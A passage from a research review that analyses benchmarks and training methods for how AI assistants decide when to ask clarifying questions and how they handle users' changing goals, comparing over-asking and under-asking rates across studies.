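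USi was less reliable in longer conversations. Sekulić and colleagues collected human replies to repeated, irrelevant and otherwise bad questions, and trained a second version on them. This version could produce sensible complaints such as "I already told you what I'm looking for," but bad questions confused it, and it sometimes drifted from its assigned need. That would be a serious fault in a test of changing goals, because if a simulated user who wants treatment starts asking about something else, the tester needs to know whether the goal has changed or the simulator has failed to keep to it.

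### DiscoBench: ambiguity in the middle of a search

In Qulac and ClariQ, the ambiguity is in the opening request. A modern search agent may discover an ambiguity only after several searches. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this second case with DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities in total.

One question begins with an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games. The agent has to identify the game, find the publisher of the previous game in the series, and then find another game by that publisher. The original question named the award. The researchers replaced the name with "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The agent can't tell that two games fit until it searches.

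At each step, the agent can search, ask or answer. A simulated user has one prepared clue for each ambiguity. If the agent asks which game the user means, the user says, "I remember it won the GWB Indie Game Awards Bronze Prize", and another search identifies *Sandrock*. If the agent asks about something else, the user replies that this isn't what needs clarifying. A wrong answer ends the conversation, so the agent gets immediate feedback, whereas a real user might not notice the wrong game until the report was finished.

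In 27% of the ambiguities, the user's description contains an error rather than matching several candidates. One user asks about a country known as the "Land of Hajimi", which doesn't exist. If the agent asks, the user says they misremembered the name and meant the Land of Windmills, the Netherlands.

Tao and colleagues compared what happened at 146 ambiguous steps that nine models had all reached. The figures are averages across the models.

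| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Answered without asking, after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Answered without asking, after more than three searches | 51.9% |

The advantage of asking was large and appeared in every model. Some of it follows from the design, because the researchers kept an ambiguity only if a single clue from the user could resolve it. Real users may not remember such a clue, such as which prize a game won. The agents also chose when to ask, so the three groups may contain different kinds of steps. An experiment that randomly assigned agents to ask or guess would give a better estimate of the benefit.

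That matters more for the comparison between the two kinds of guessing. Tao and colleagues conclude that agents often notice several candidates but keep searching when they should ask. This is plausible, since searching can't reveal which game the user has in mind. But agents probably also search more when a step is difficult, and the difficulty would lower their success rate whatever they did. The gap in success rates is under five percentage points on average, and one of the nine models did slightly better after more searches. The figures are good reason to doubt that extra searching can replace a question, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

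Ambiguity was clearly a large part of the difficulty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41% of the questions correctly with the ambiguities and 81% without them. The tested models now have successors, and how often current models ask clarifying questions is a separate issue from how useful asking is.

### Why a fixed need hides a change of goal

DiscoBench is a much better test of a modern assistant than Qulac, but both are limited because each conversation has one target from beginning to end. The user who misremembers the Land of Windmills corrects the description, but is looking for the Netherlands throughout.

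Qulac's notation makes the limitation easy to see. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues write the user's answer as

*A*(*t*, *f*, *q*) → *a*

where *t* is the topic, *f* is the need, *q* is the question and *a* is the answer. Nothing in the formula depends on when the assistant asks. A user who wants a Volvo dealer gives the same answer in the first message and the tenth. The multi-turn version of USi also takes the conversation so far into account, but its need is still fixed.

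A test of changing goals would need *f* to become a second need, *f*′, during the conversation. If the need never changes, silently retaining the old goal is always correct, so the test can't catch an assistant that would wrongly ignore a change. It might catch an assistant that abandons the user's need for no reason, but it has no message likely to prompt that mistake.

The datasets can still test whether an assistant finds a useful question and whether it uses the answer. They also provide sets of different needs that real people may have when they use the same words, and such sets are hard to invent.

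### Turning a search topic into a test

ClariQ lists four needs for the topic "Neil Young": buying albums, finding biographical information, finding lyrics or sheet music, and finding tour dates. A test could pair buying albums with finding lyrics or sheet music.

Suppose a user asks for a Neil Young album to give their father for his birthday, and the assistant suggests three. The user then writes, "He's just started learning the guitar. What would be best for that?" The user may still want an album and be mentioning the guitar to help the assistant choose one, or they may have decided that sheet music would make a better present.

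The test designer would write several versions of the conversation with the same text but a different hidden goal in each. The last column gives the simulated user's answer if the assistant asks, "Would you like an album he can play along to, or sheet music?"

| What the user now wants | Effect on the standing goal | Useful result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An album with simple songs | Kept, with a new detail | A suitable album | "An album." |
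| Sheet music instead | Album replaced | Sheet music for a beginner | "Sheet music." |
| Both | Sheet music added | One of each | "Both, please." |

If the assistant can give only one result, as a voice assistant might, silent retention succeeds in the first version and fails in the second, while silent adoption does the reverse. The assistant sees the same text in both, so if the two versions are equally common, no way of guessing can be right more than half the time on average. An assistant that asks and applies the answer can succeed in both.

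On a screen, the assistant could show an album and sheet music together. This might satisfy all three users without the assistant asking a question, and the scoring should allow for that. As with the jazz tickets, this doesn't work if the assistant is going to place an order.

The test also needs messages that don't call for a clarifying question. "He'd rather have sheet music, so what do you suggest?" openly revises the goal, while "He already has *Harvest*, so what else is there?" only narrows the choice of album. If an assistant responds to either message by asking whether the user still wants an album, it is asking an unnecessary question.

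Faceted topics suit this method better than ambiguous ones, because it is hard to write a natural message that could either continue a search for a Minnesota radio programme or begin one for a New Jersey newspaper. Even within a faceted topic, many pairs of needs would make the conversation strained. Search logs could help designers choose suitable pairs. Clarke and colleagues developed the TREC topics using a method that found queries likely to occur in the same search session. Similar data could show which needs people tend to move between, though not whether they had given up the first one.

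### What human judges would have to add

Qulac's existing labels cover only part of this test. TREC's assessors judged whether a page helps someone buy a Neil Young album, not whether a beginner could play along to it. ClariQ's ratings apply to opening requests, and the message about the guitar makes no sense without the conversation before it. Human judges would have to supply the following:

| Label | In the Neil Young example |
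|---|---|
| The standing goal before the new message | An album as a birthday present for the user's father |
| The reasonable readings of the message | An album, sheet music or both |
| How likely each reading is | The share of judges who think the user means it |
| Which requirements survive under each reading | It is always a present for the father, but not always an album |
| Which results are acceptable under each reading | Includes any result that suits all of them |
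| How bad a wrong guess would be, compared with a question | Trivial for a suggestion, worse for an order |

The likelihood of each reading matters because the designer uses equal numbers of each version only for convenience. If nine in ten users would still want an album, a system that kept assuming this without asking would be right 90% of the time, and asking might not be worthwhile when only a suggestion is at stake. The test could report results for each version separately, then weight them by how often each reading is likely to occur.

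The judges should work independently and without seeing the hidden goals. Someone who has just written a conversation to be ambiguous will probably find it ambiguous. If every judge thinks the user still wants an album, the designer should move the message to the set that needs no question.

Even careful judges can only say what a user might mean. To find out how often people switch from albums to sheet music, researchers would have to ask people during their own searches and have them note when they drop one goal for another. Those notes could also determine when a simulated user's goal changes. At each turn, the simulator would receive the user's current need from a fixed record, and a separate check would compare its answer with that need. If the simulated user asked for tour dates, the tester could look up whether the goal had changed or the simulator had made a mistake.

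## Measuring over-asking and under-asking

Testers need two figures to estimate under-asking and over-asking. The ask rate is the share of ambiguous requests that the assistant asks about, and the direct-answer rate is the share of clear requests that it answers without asking.

Either rate alone is easy to inflate. An assistant that always asks has an ask rate of 100% and a direct-answer rate of zero, and one that never asks has the reverse. An assistant that asked about 30% of messages at random would have an ask rate of 30% and a direct-answer rate of 70%. In all three cases the rates add up to 100%, so a total above 100% means the assistant can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones at least some of the time.

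### When ambiguous messages are rare

Even a detector that catches most ambiguous messages and rarely flags clear ones can prompt mostly needless questions if few messages are ambiguous. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages are ambiguous, and that a detector prompts a question for 84% of those, roughly the recall of the trained detector on UC-Bench, and for about 10% of the rest. It would prompt 42 useful questions and about 95 needless ones. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would get about two needless questions a day and slightly less than one useful one.

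| Policy | Useful questions | Needless questions | Ambiguous messages missed | Messages handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Detector with 10% false alarms | 42 | 95 | 8 | 897 |
| Detector with 2% false alarms | 42 | 19 | 8 | 973 |
| Always ask | 50 | 950 | 0 | 50 |

Raising the detector's recall to 100% would add only eight useful questions. Lowering its false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would remove 76 unnecessary ones, and about two thirds of the remaining questions would be useful.

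The last column shows why overall accuracy can mislead. An assistant that never asks handles 95% of these messages correctly, more than the detector with 10% false alarms. If half the messages were ambiguous, the same detector would handle 87% correctly, and the assistant that never asks only 50%. Which assistant scores higher can therefore depend on the benchmark's mix of requests.

Whether the detector is worth using also depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a question. With 10% false alarms, the detector triggers 137 questions to prevent 42 possible mistakes, so it beats never asking only if the average mistake is at least 3.3 times as bad as a question. With 2% false alarms, the threshold is about 1.5 times. In the jazz ticket example, silently keeping the old goal had an expected loss 2.4 times the loss from asking a question. If that were typical, the detector would be worth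 using with 2% false alarms but not with 10%.

### When the user's answer doesn't help

ClarifyMT-Bench, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, tests whether models keep asking until they have the information they need. It contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Please tell me about the seal" and "Recommend a good movie," with 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. Each request leads to six conversations, one for each type of reply a simulated user gives to a question, for a total of 6,120. The assistant should answer if the user supplies the missing detail, or declines to give it and tells the assistant to proceed. It should generally ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

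Because every opening request is ambiguous, answering one straight away counts as under-asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this 11% of the time, GPT-4.1 22%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 25% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 47%. Some of these answers seem reasonable. Claude asked least often about requests with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing", and most people who type that would probably be happy with an overview.

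The users' replies make it possible to calculate both rates. The table averages the scores for the four unhelpful kinds of reply together, and averages those for precise replies and refusals separately.

| Model | Asked again after an unhelpful reply | Answered after a precise reply or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 55.0% |
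| Qwen-2.5-72B | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.5% | 84.8% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little. This holds for opening requests and for Qwen-2.5-7B, but Claude and Gemini mostly ask too much after the user replies. When users refused to clarify, Gemini asked again about 85% of the time. Overall accuracy hides this over-asking because four of the six kinds of reply call for another question. An assistant that always asked would score 67%, more than OpenAI's o3 at 64%.

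The benchmark's scores may fall as a conversation goes on because of how they are calculated, even if models remain just as willing to ask. Qwen-2.5-7B's score falls from 87% on the first turn to 51% on the second and 21% on the third. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within one percentage point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's accuracy after the user's reply, as one would expect if a model had to get both turns right to score on the second.

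Luo and colleagues raised Qwen-2.5-7B's ask rate without retraining it. Their system, ClarifyAgent, prompts the model to list what is missing, guess what kind of user it has, and then decide whether to ask or answer. With these prompts, the model asked again after 90% of unhelpful replies, up from 44.5%, while its direct-answer rate stayed at about 85%. The guess is a strong hint because the kind of user largely determines the correct action in this benchmark. But even without this step, the model asked again 76% of the time and answered directly 92% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the guess.

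### Noticing ambiguity and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models' answers reflect the ambiguity they recognise in a question. It used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. Ten models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows four of the models.

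| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions asked about | Clear questions asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The models recognise more ambiguity than they ask about, but they are poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o also judged 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, along with 65% of the questions that annotators had rewritten to remove an ambiguity. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have bothered most users who had a clear question. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its requests for clarification did not indicate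 that a question was ambiguous.

A low ask rate is also easier to defend for factual questions than for most requests. A model can name the actress in each version of *Annie*, which is quicker than asking which version the user meant and is useful to everyone. Su and Cardie's scheme counts that response as an answer without a clarifying question. These models are now several generations old, and being told to answer may have discouraged them from asking questions.

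When Su and Cardie then gave the models Wikipedia passages relevant to each question, the models asked even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ask rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o stopped asking altogether. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether it is still ambiguous. That would be a problem for an assistant that searches the web before it replies.

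But the passages also reduced needless questions. With them, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about 2.4% of ambiguous requests, down from 4.9%, and 0.5% of clear ones, down from 5.4%. GPT-4o also got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. With the passages, it judged 62% of ambiguous questions and 36% of clear ones ambiguous, so the gap grew from 18 percentage points to 27.

### Agents on long tasks

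*LHAW* uses a better test of whether a question was needed. It removed a piece of information from each task, then ran AI agents on the task several times. It labeled the missing information critical if the agents always failed, harmless if they always succeeded, and in between if the results varied. The label therefore depends on how the agents did without the information rather than on how ambiguous the wording looks. The benchmark has 285 of these tasks, and the agents could ask a simulated user questions.

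The agents differed greatly in how often they asked. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking helped GPT-5.2, which solved 91% of these tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 69% when it couldn't ask. Sonnet solved 79% whether or not it could ask.

The researchers had a language model review every attempt that included at least one question. It found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It found under-asking in 31% of attempts by Gemini 3 Flash, 27% by Gemini 3 Pro and 21% by GPT-5.2. An attempt can have both faults if the agent asks unnecessary questions and omits a necessary one.

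These figures leave out attempts in which the model asked no questions, including those where it should have asked. Gemini 3 Flash's 31%, for example, excludes all of its software repairs because it asked no questions in them. The reviewing model also seems to have been strict. It criticized the quality of the questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts, and its most common criticism across models was that a question covered several things at once.

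An agent's ask rate also depends on what it knows about the user's time. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different instructions for 300 attempts at tasks involving software tools. The score in this table includes partial progress as well as complete success.

| Instruction about the user | Questions asked | Gain in score from asking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
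| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 |

The 62 extra questions between the first row and the second added 6.6 points. The next 80 added only 2.3, so most of the useful questions had probably been asked by then. A company may be able to make its assistant ask less with one sentence in the prompt, but the assistant will also skip some good questions.

### What people ask about

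People often don't ask about ambiguity, so they may not be a good standard for how often an assistant should ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations from a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but can't place blocks. The other, the builder, follows the architect's instructions. The researchers also gave language models the same conversations up to selected points and compared their replies with the builders'.

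The conversations contained 40 ambiguous references, such as "the red end". Only one came close to being the subject of a later clarifying question. Many were harmless, since the listener doesn't need to know exactly what "that" means in "that's perfect". The players asked 182 clarifying questions, typically about the task, such as "what color blocks?" They also asked 218 questions to confirm something, and builders often placed some blocks and then asked, "like that?"

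Guessing sometimes caused extra work. When an architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong block and had to redo the work. A model given the same instruction asked which block the architect meant.

Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more than people about references and less about the task. The evidence on references is thin. Of 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five and the human builders about none. But the prompt told the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and only one person judged which questions were relevant. The conclusion about the task rests mainly on people checking finished work and interrupting to guess a pattern ("Are we repeating the structure?"), which the models didn't do. When an instruction left out a colour or a direction,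 the models asked much the same questions as people.

The researchers also suggest that reasoning helps models ask. Llama 2 asked about none of the 16 references by default and about three when its prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning. But the reasoning in that example leads to the question "Which of the three blue blocks would you like the red block placed on?", so Llama 2 may have copied the idea of asking about a reference.

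A benchmark with only two actions would count the builders' guesses as under-asking. But guessing makes sense in this game because moving a block takes seconds and the architect is there to object. Building something and asking "like that?" works much like stating an assumption that the user is almost certain to check.

### How training changes the rates

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to ask before it answers. They started with exam-style questions that had known answers, removed details needed to answer them, and listed those details. One example reads, "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The patient's age and medical history are missing, as are the details of the ECG. A larger model plays the user, reveals only what the trained model asks for, and decides the rewards:

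| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

On AskMind, a set of incomplete questions made the same way, accuracy rose from 33% to 62% after training. The share of the model's answers given with every missing detail obtained rose from 21% to 68%. The highest reward for a question goes to one that covers everything, which may encourage the compound questions that users find hard to answer.

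Zhao and colleagues also tested the model on IN3, a collection of vague and clear instructions for AI agents. Training raised its ask rate from 65% to 94% but lowered its direct-answer rate from 100% to 62.5%. A second version, trained on questions containing false claims, had rates of 100% and 50%. The sum of the two rates fell from about 165% before training to 157% for the first version and 150% for the second. So on this test, training made the models more likely to ask about any instruction, but no better at telling vague instructions from clear ones.

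The rewards are a likely explanation. Every training question had something missing or wrong, so the model never earned anything for answering a clear request immediately, and it lost 2 points for answering early. The test was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/17 or 1/8, which suggests the test had 17 vague instructions and 8 clear ones. The fall to 62.5% would then be a difference of three instructions.

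Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, tried to teach a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, when a question is worth asking. They pause a training conversation and continue it several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it proceeds as it likes. The value of question *z* at point *h* is

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

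where *Q* is the average result after asking and *V* the average result of letting the agent proceed. This is the value of information again, except that it measures what the answer is worth to this particular agent, which may misuse it, and not to an ideal one.

A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value and prompts the agent to ask a question only when the prediction is above zero. The agent and the controller train together because a question can become more or less valuable as the agent improves. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in six tests.

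The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3. Its overall accuracy on vague and clear instructions was 83.95%, compared with 65.74% for the untrained model and 77.47% for the best alternative method. Huang and colleagues don't report how often it answered clear instructions directly, but that rate must be below 83.95%, because overall accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by the mix of instructions. If half the instructions were clear, the rate would be about 82%. If only one in eight were clear, it would be about 72%, and an assistant that always asked would have an overall accuracy of 87.5%, higher than the trained agent's.

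CLEAT may still be an improvement, since the agent also obtained more of the missing details after training, 68% compared with 54% before. But Huang and colleagues don't penalize questions themselves unless a benchmark does, so little besides a limit on the number of turns keeps the agent from wasting the user's time. The method also requires replaying a conversation from the same point, which is possible only with a simulated user.

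### Why these figures can't be pooled

GPT-4.1 appears in three of these studies, and its ask rate on ambiguous requests ranges from almost zero to more than three quarters:

| Test | Ask rate |
|---|---|
| ClarifyMT-Bench, opening requests | 77.7% |
| IN3, with at most two turns | 64.7% |
| IN3, with at most three turns | 17.7% |
| Su and Cardie's factual questions | 0.3% |

These studies tested the same model, GPT-4.1, in different ways. Luo and colleagues had it choose between asking and answering, while Su and Cardie asked it for an answer. Even on IN3, changing the rules of the conversation more than tripled the rate. An average of the four numbers wouldn't describe how GPT-4.1 behaves in any of the tests.

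The percentages also measure different things. The 38% for GPT-5.2 in LHAW is a share of attempts that included a question, the figures from ClarifyMT-Bench are shares of turns, and CLEAT's 83.95% combines vague and clear instructions. LHAW's labels depend on whether agents failed, while the labels for ClariQ and for Su and Cardie's questions depend on what annotators thought of the wording. A comparison between two assistants is fair only if it uses a single test and includes both the over-asking and under-asking rates.

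Most of these tests also involve requests with missing information rather than possible changes of goal. LHAW leaves out ambiguity that comes from conflicting context, and both Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested goals that evolve. A model that rarely asks about missing details may ask even less about a possible change, because it can keep working from the old goal. When it doesn't ask, the ask rate doesn't show whether it silently adopted a new goal or kept the old one.

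ClarifyMT-Bench comes closest to testing changed goals, because it includes contradictory and off-topic user replies. Luo and colleagues give the examples "It's urgent. No rush actually." for contradictory replies and "Let's talk about something else." for off-topic ones. Their labels generally require the assistant to ask again after both kinds. But most people would take the first example as a correction and the second as a change of subject, so an assistant that understood the user and accepted both without a question would lose marks.

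## Testing assistants on changes the user does not announce

In the tests by Tack and colleagues, users announce every revision, but real users may change their goals without saying so. *Beyond Oracle Communication*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark for these unannounced changes. It adapts tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from simulated customer-service desks for a retailer and an airline.

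### How Drift-Bench++ works

1. Build valid alternative goals. Suppose a shopper wants black, wide-leg jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20. The benchmark can add a requirement (faux fur), drop one (the size), replace one (grey for black) or switch to another task. It keeps an alternative only if a program can carry it out and find a valid answer.
2. Start from a faulty request. A language model rewrites the request so that it omits, distorts or obscures something, for example by replacing the $20 limit with "options that fit my budget". That model and a second one must then independently identify the same fault, and a program checks its effect. In this case, the number of acceptable purchases rises from 14 to 25. These checks rejected 31% of the rewritten requests for WebShop and nearly half of the others.
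3. Let the goal change silently. In the main tests, each user has one opportunity to change their goal, and normally takes it 60% of the time. The user doesn't announce the change, but later answers reflect it.
4. Charge for the user's time. The user starts with 10 units of patience. A question costs 2 and a rejected proposal costs 4, while searching is free. An assistant that can't afford its next question or proposal gets one final attempt.
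5. Score the final action against the current goal. A program checks what the assistant bought, booked or changed.

The kinds of fault come from *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark in which users had fixed goals and unlimited patience.

Under these penalties, the first question does the assistant very little harm. Whether it asks no questions or one, it can have two proposals rejected and still make a third. A second question leaves it with two attempts, and a fourth leaves it with one. By the earlier formula, if a request has only two readings and either wrong guess carries a penalty of 4, asking a question with a penalty of 2 is never better than making the better guess. Questions can still help in Drift-Bench++ because a faulty request often has more than two readings, and because an assistant that runs out of attempts fails the task.

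The assistant often has no sign that the goal has changed. Any change that is due happens after the assistant makes a proposal, just before the program judges it. A shopper may therefore reject the black jeans they asked for because they now want grey ones. An attentive assistant could, however, notice that the jazz request fits badly with a family weekend and ask about it. Drift-Bench++ mainly tests how well an assistant recovers from a hidden change, rather than whether it recognises a message that may signal one.

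### When a question changes the user's mind

The parents planning the family trip might not think of hiring a babysitter until the assistant asks whether the children are coming to the jazz show, in which case the question causes the change of goal.

Drift-Bench++ includes unannounced changes. In one conversation, a shopper wants 22-inch natural hair extensions for at most $120. The assistant asks what "natural" means and what the budget is. The shopper answers both questions, then silently adds a requirement, "quality materials". Before the final purchase, the shopper silently drops that requirement and the one for natural hair. The purchase succeeds, although the assistant never learns of either change.

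A program decides whether a question can trigger a change by comparing the question's words with the requirements that could change. If they match, the simulated user's chance of reconsidering depends on their personality. It is 20% for the "rational" user in the main tests and 80% for a "dependent" user, who relies on the assistant for guidance. The match determines only the type of change, such as replacing one value with another, so a question about colour could lead the shopper to change the size. Real people seem more likely to reconsider what they were asked about.

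If every question could trigger an extra goal change, assistants that asked often would face a harder test. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each user a fixed number of opportunities to change their goal, one for the rational user and two for the dependent user. A change triggered by a question uses up one of these opportunities.

This limits the number of changes but doesn't make them equally likely for every assistant. With a rational user, an assistant that proposes immediately faces a 60% chance of a change. If it first asks a relevant question, the chance is about 68%, because the question triggers a change 20% of the time and the usual 60% chance applies otherwise. The difference is larger with a dependent user, whose scheduled changes come only after the user has lost some patience. An assistant whose first proposal is right faces no change, while one that first asks a relevant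 question faces an 80% chance of one. The main results may therefore slightly understate the benefit of asking.

### What the scores measure

Six of the benchmark's measures matter most here:

- Success is the average score of the final action. WebShop gives partial credit, so a score of 52% doesn't mean that the assistant solved 52% of the tasks. On the retail and airline tasks, each attempt simply passes or fails.
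- Success after a change is the same average for conversations in which a change altered the correct answer.
- Stale failures are failures after such a change in which the final action would have satisfied the goal the user had just abandoned. The benchmark reports them as a share of failures, not of all conversations.
- Success with full information comes from conversations in which the assistant learned every hidden requirement before its final action. Zhang and colleagues call this "earned" success.
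- Success by inference comes from conversations in which at least one requirement was still hidden.
- Patience left is what remains of the user's patience at the end.

The average score for conversations that had something hidden is the sum of success with full information and success by inference. An assistant can also discover requirements by searching the shop's records, so even one that never asks can have some success with full information. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, makes a similar distinction. Its simulated user records whether each hidden requirement was completed, inferred or provided.

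### How much asking helped

The main comparison used DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the rational user. In one condition the model couldn't ask questions, and in the other it could ask whenever the user's words left it unsure. The table shows each result without questions, then with them. All figures except patience are percentages.

| Measure | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 52.54 → 54.80 | 49.85 → 67.57 | 46.64 → 55.30 |
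| Success after a change | 45.93 → 48.82 | 33.25 → 56.11 | 28.67 → 40.84 |
| Stale failures, as a share of failures after a change | 9.69 → 8.43 | 65.60 → 72.00 | 34.73 → 41.27 |
| Success with full information | not reported → 19.23 | 27.64 → 31.26 | 9.55 → 18.69 |
| Success by inference | not reported → 31.38 | 16.00 → 32.20 | 22.78 → 33.66 |
| Patience left, out of 10 | 4.49 → 2.35 | 5.87 → 4.93 | 5.18 → 4.64 |

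Asking raised success by about 2 points on WebShop, 18 on the retail tasks and 9 on the airline tasks. The airline gain is the least certain, because those scores varied by about 4 points between runs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking helps more on the service desks because mistakes there have greater consequences, such as changing a customer's order. The scoring probably matters too. A WebShop assistant gets partial credit for buying nearly the right jeans, and several products may be fully acceptable, whereas one wrong item number fails a service-desk task.

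The comparison also depends on the model. DeepSeek's gain of 2.3 points on WebShop is unusually small, since the four other models tested gained between 4.8 and 7.5. On the retail tasks, all five models gained more than 15 points.

Most of the benefit of asking on the service desks didn't depend on a change of goal. When Zhang and colleagues turned the changes off, asking still raised success by 13.5 points on the retail tasks and 5.6 on the airline tasks, but by only 0.9 on WebShop. The assistant was therefore mostly using questions to repair the faulty opening request. Silent changes added only about 1 to 4 points to the benefit of asking, and they lowered success even when the assistant could ask, from 86.85% to 67.57% on the retail tasks.

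The retail assistant also usually succeeded without full information. Success with full information rose by less than 4 points, while success by inference doubled. A partial answer may have made the remaining guesses easier, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

When the assistant could ask questions on the retail tasks, stale failures fell from roughly 44% to 32% of all conversations in which the correct answer changed. Their share of failures after a change rose from 66% to 72%, but that figure can be misleading because the assistant failed much less often in those conversations.

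### When asking made things worse

Zhang and colleagues also adapted more elaborate methods of asking. One of them, Belief Graph, keeps a map of what the user might want and asks about the uncertain part that seems to matter most. On WebShop, it scored 45.60%, about 7 points below the assistant that couldn't ask. It used more patience than that assistant, but learned every hidden requirement in only 14% of conversations, compared with 34% for simple asking. Its questions probably used up patience without revealing enough.

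Belief Graph also had the lowest share of stale failures on WebShop, at 4.43%. Its failures mostly had other causes, so a low share doesn't show that an assistant handles changes well. On the retail and airline tasks, Belief Graph did better than the assistant that didn't ask. On WebShop, two other methods, ProductAgent and CTA, beat that assistant by less than a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

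Even relevant questions may not help much. The strongest method overall, Self-Evolving, keeps notes on which questions worked in earlier tasks. With GPT-5.5 on WebShop, it asked about something still hidden 76% of the time, compared with 69% for simple asking. But it learned all the hidden requirements less often (13% versus 20%), and its success was about 3 points lower, though it still did better than not asking.

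Bao and colleagues found that conversation with the user could also hurt an agent's performance when the user's goals did not change. Clarification helped agents working with operating systems and databases, which they could inspect, but worsened the performance of those calling outside services whose workings they couldn't see. The researchers attribute the harm to context overload.

### Misunderstandings in real use

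To check whether such problems occur outside simulations, Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions from an unnamed commercial agent platform. The sessions covered ten weeks, and each had at least two messages from the user. Two language models judged whether later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Of the sessions on which both models agreed, 23.7% showed some misalignment between the request and what the user wanted.

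This figure includes requests that were faulty from the start as well as changes of goal, so a user who corrects a mistyped date would count even though their goal never changed. It leaves out sessions with only one user message and sessions on which the judges disagreed. The judges may have agreed more easily on obvious misunderstandings, or on obviously smooth sessions, so the true rate across the platform could be higher or lower.

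The judges could detect a change only if the user's messages revealed it. Someone who changed their mind, got the wrong result and left without comment would look like a satisfied user. The analysis can't show how often users change their minds without ever revealing it, but it does show that they often have to correct or revise their requests. Sessions with misalignment also needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than similar sessions without it, although some of those tasks may have been harder.

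### How quickly an assistant recovers

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how long an agent takes to respond to a new goal, using 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. The simulated user works through a planned list of goals, such as unlocking a bank card and then disputing a charge. The user often announces the change of goal, and sometimes moves on when the agent asks "anything else?"

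After a user changes goals, the benchmark counts how many turns the agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, to use a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. If the user changes goals at turn 10 and the agent reaches these steps at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the user to a human, whether or not it achieves the goal, so the recovery rate is a weak guide to performance. Among the three models tested on the new airline tasks, all now old, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher overall task score (69.9% compared with 59.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered from only 48.6%, often continuing with the old plan for several turns.

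Rana and colleagues say they haven't yet tested implicit changes. To adapt their measure, a tester would need to record when the user's goal changed and count a relevant question or stated assumption as a first response. A reply like "I'll add the jazz show" acknowledges the message but doesn't show that the assistant has considered the children.

Faster recovery isn't always better. Drift-Bench++ measures recovery by counting the turns between a change and an accepted proposal, only in conversations that succeed. On WebShop, the assistant that could ask questions took 8.6 turns on average, twice as many as the one that couldn't, but it did slightly better after a change. Some of the extra turns were presumably useful questions.

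### What simulated users leave out

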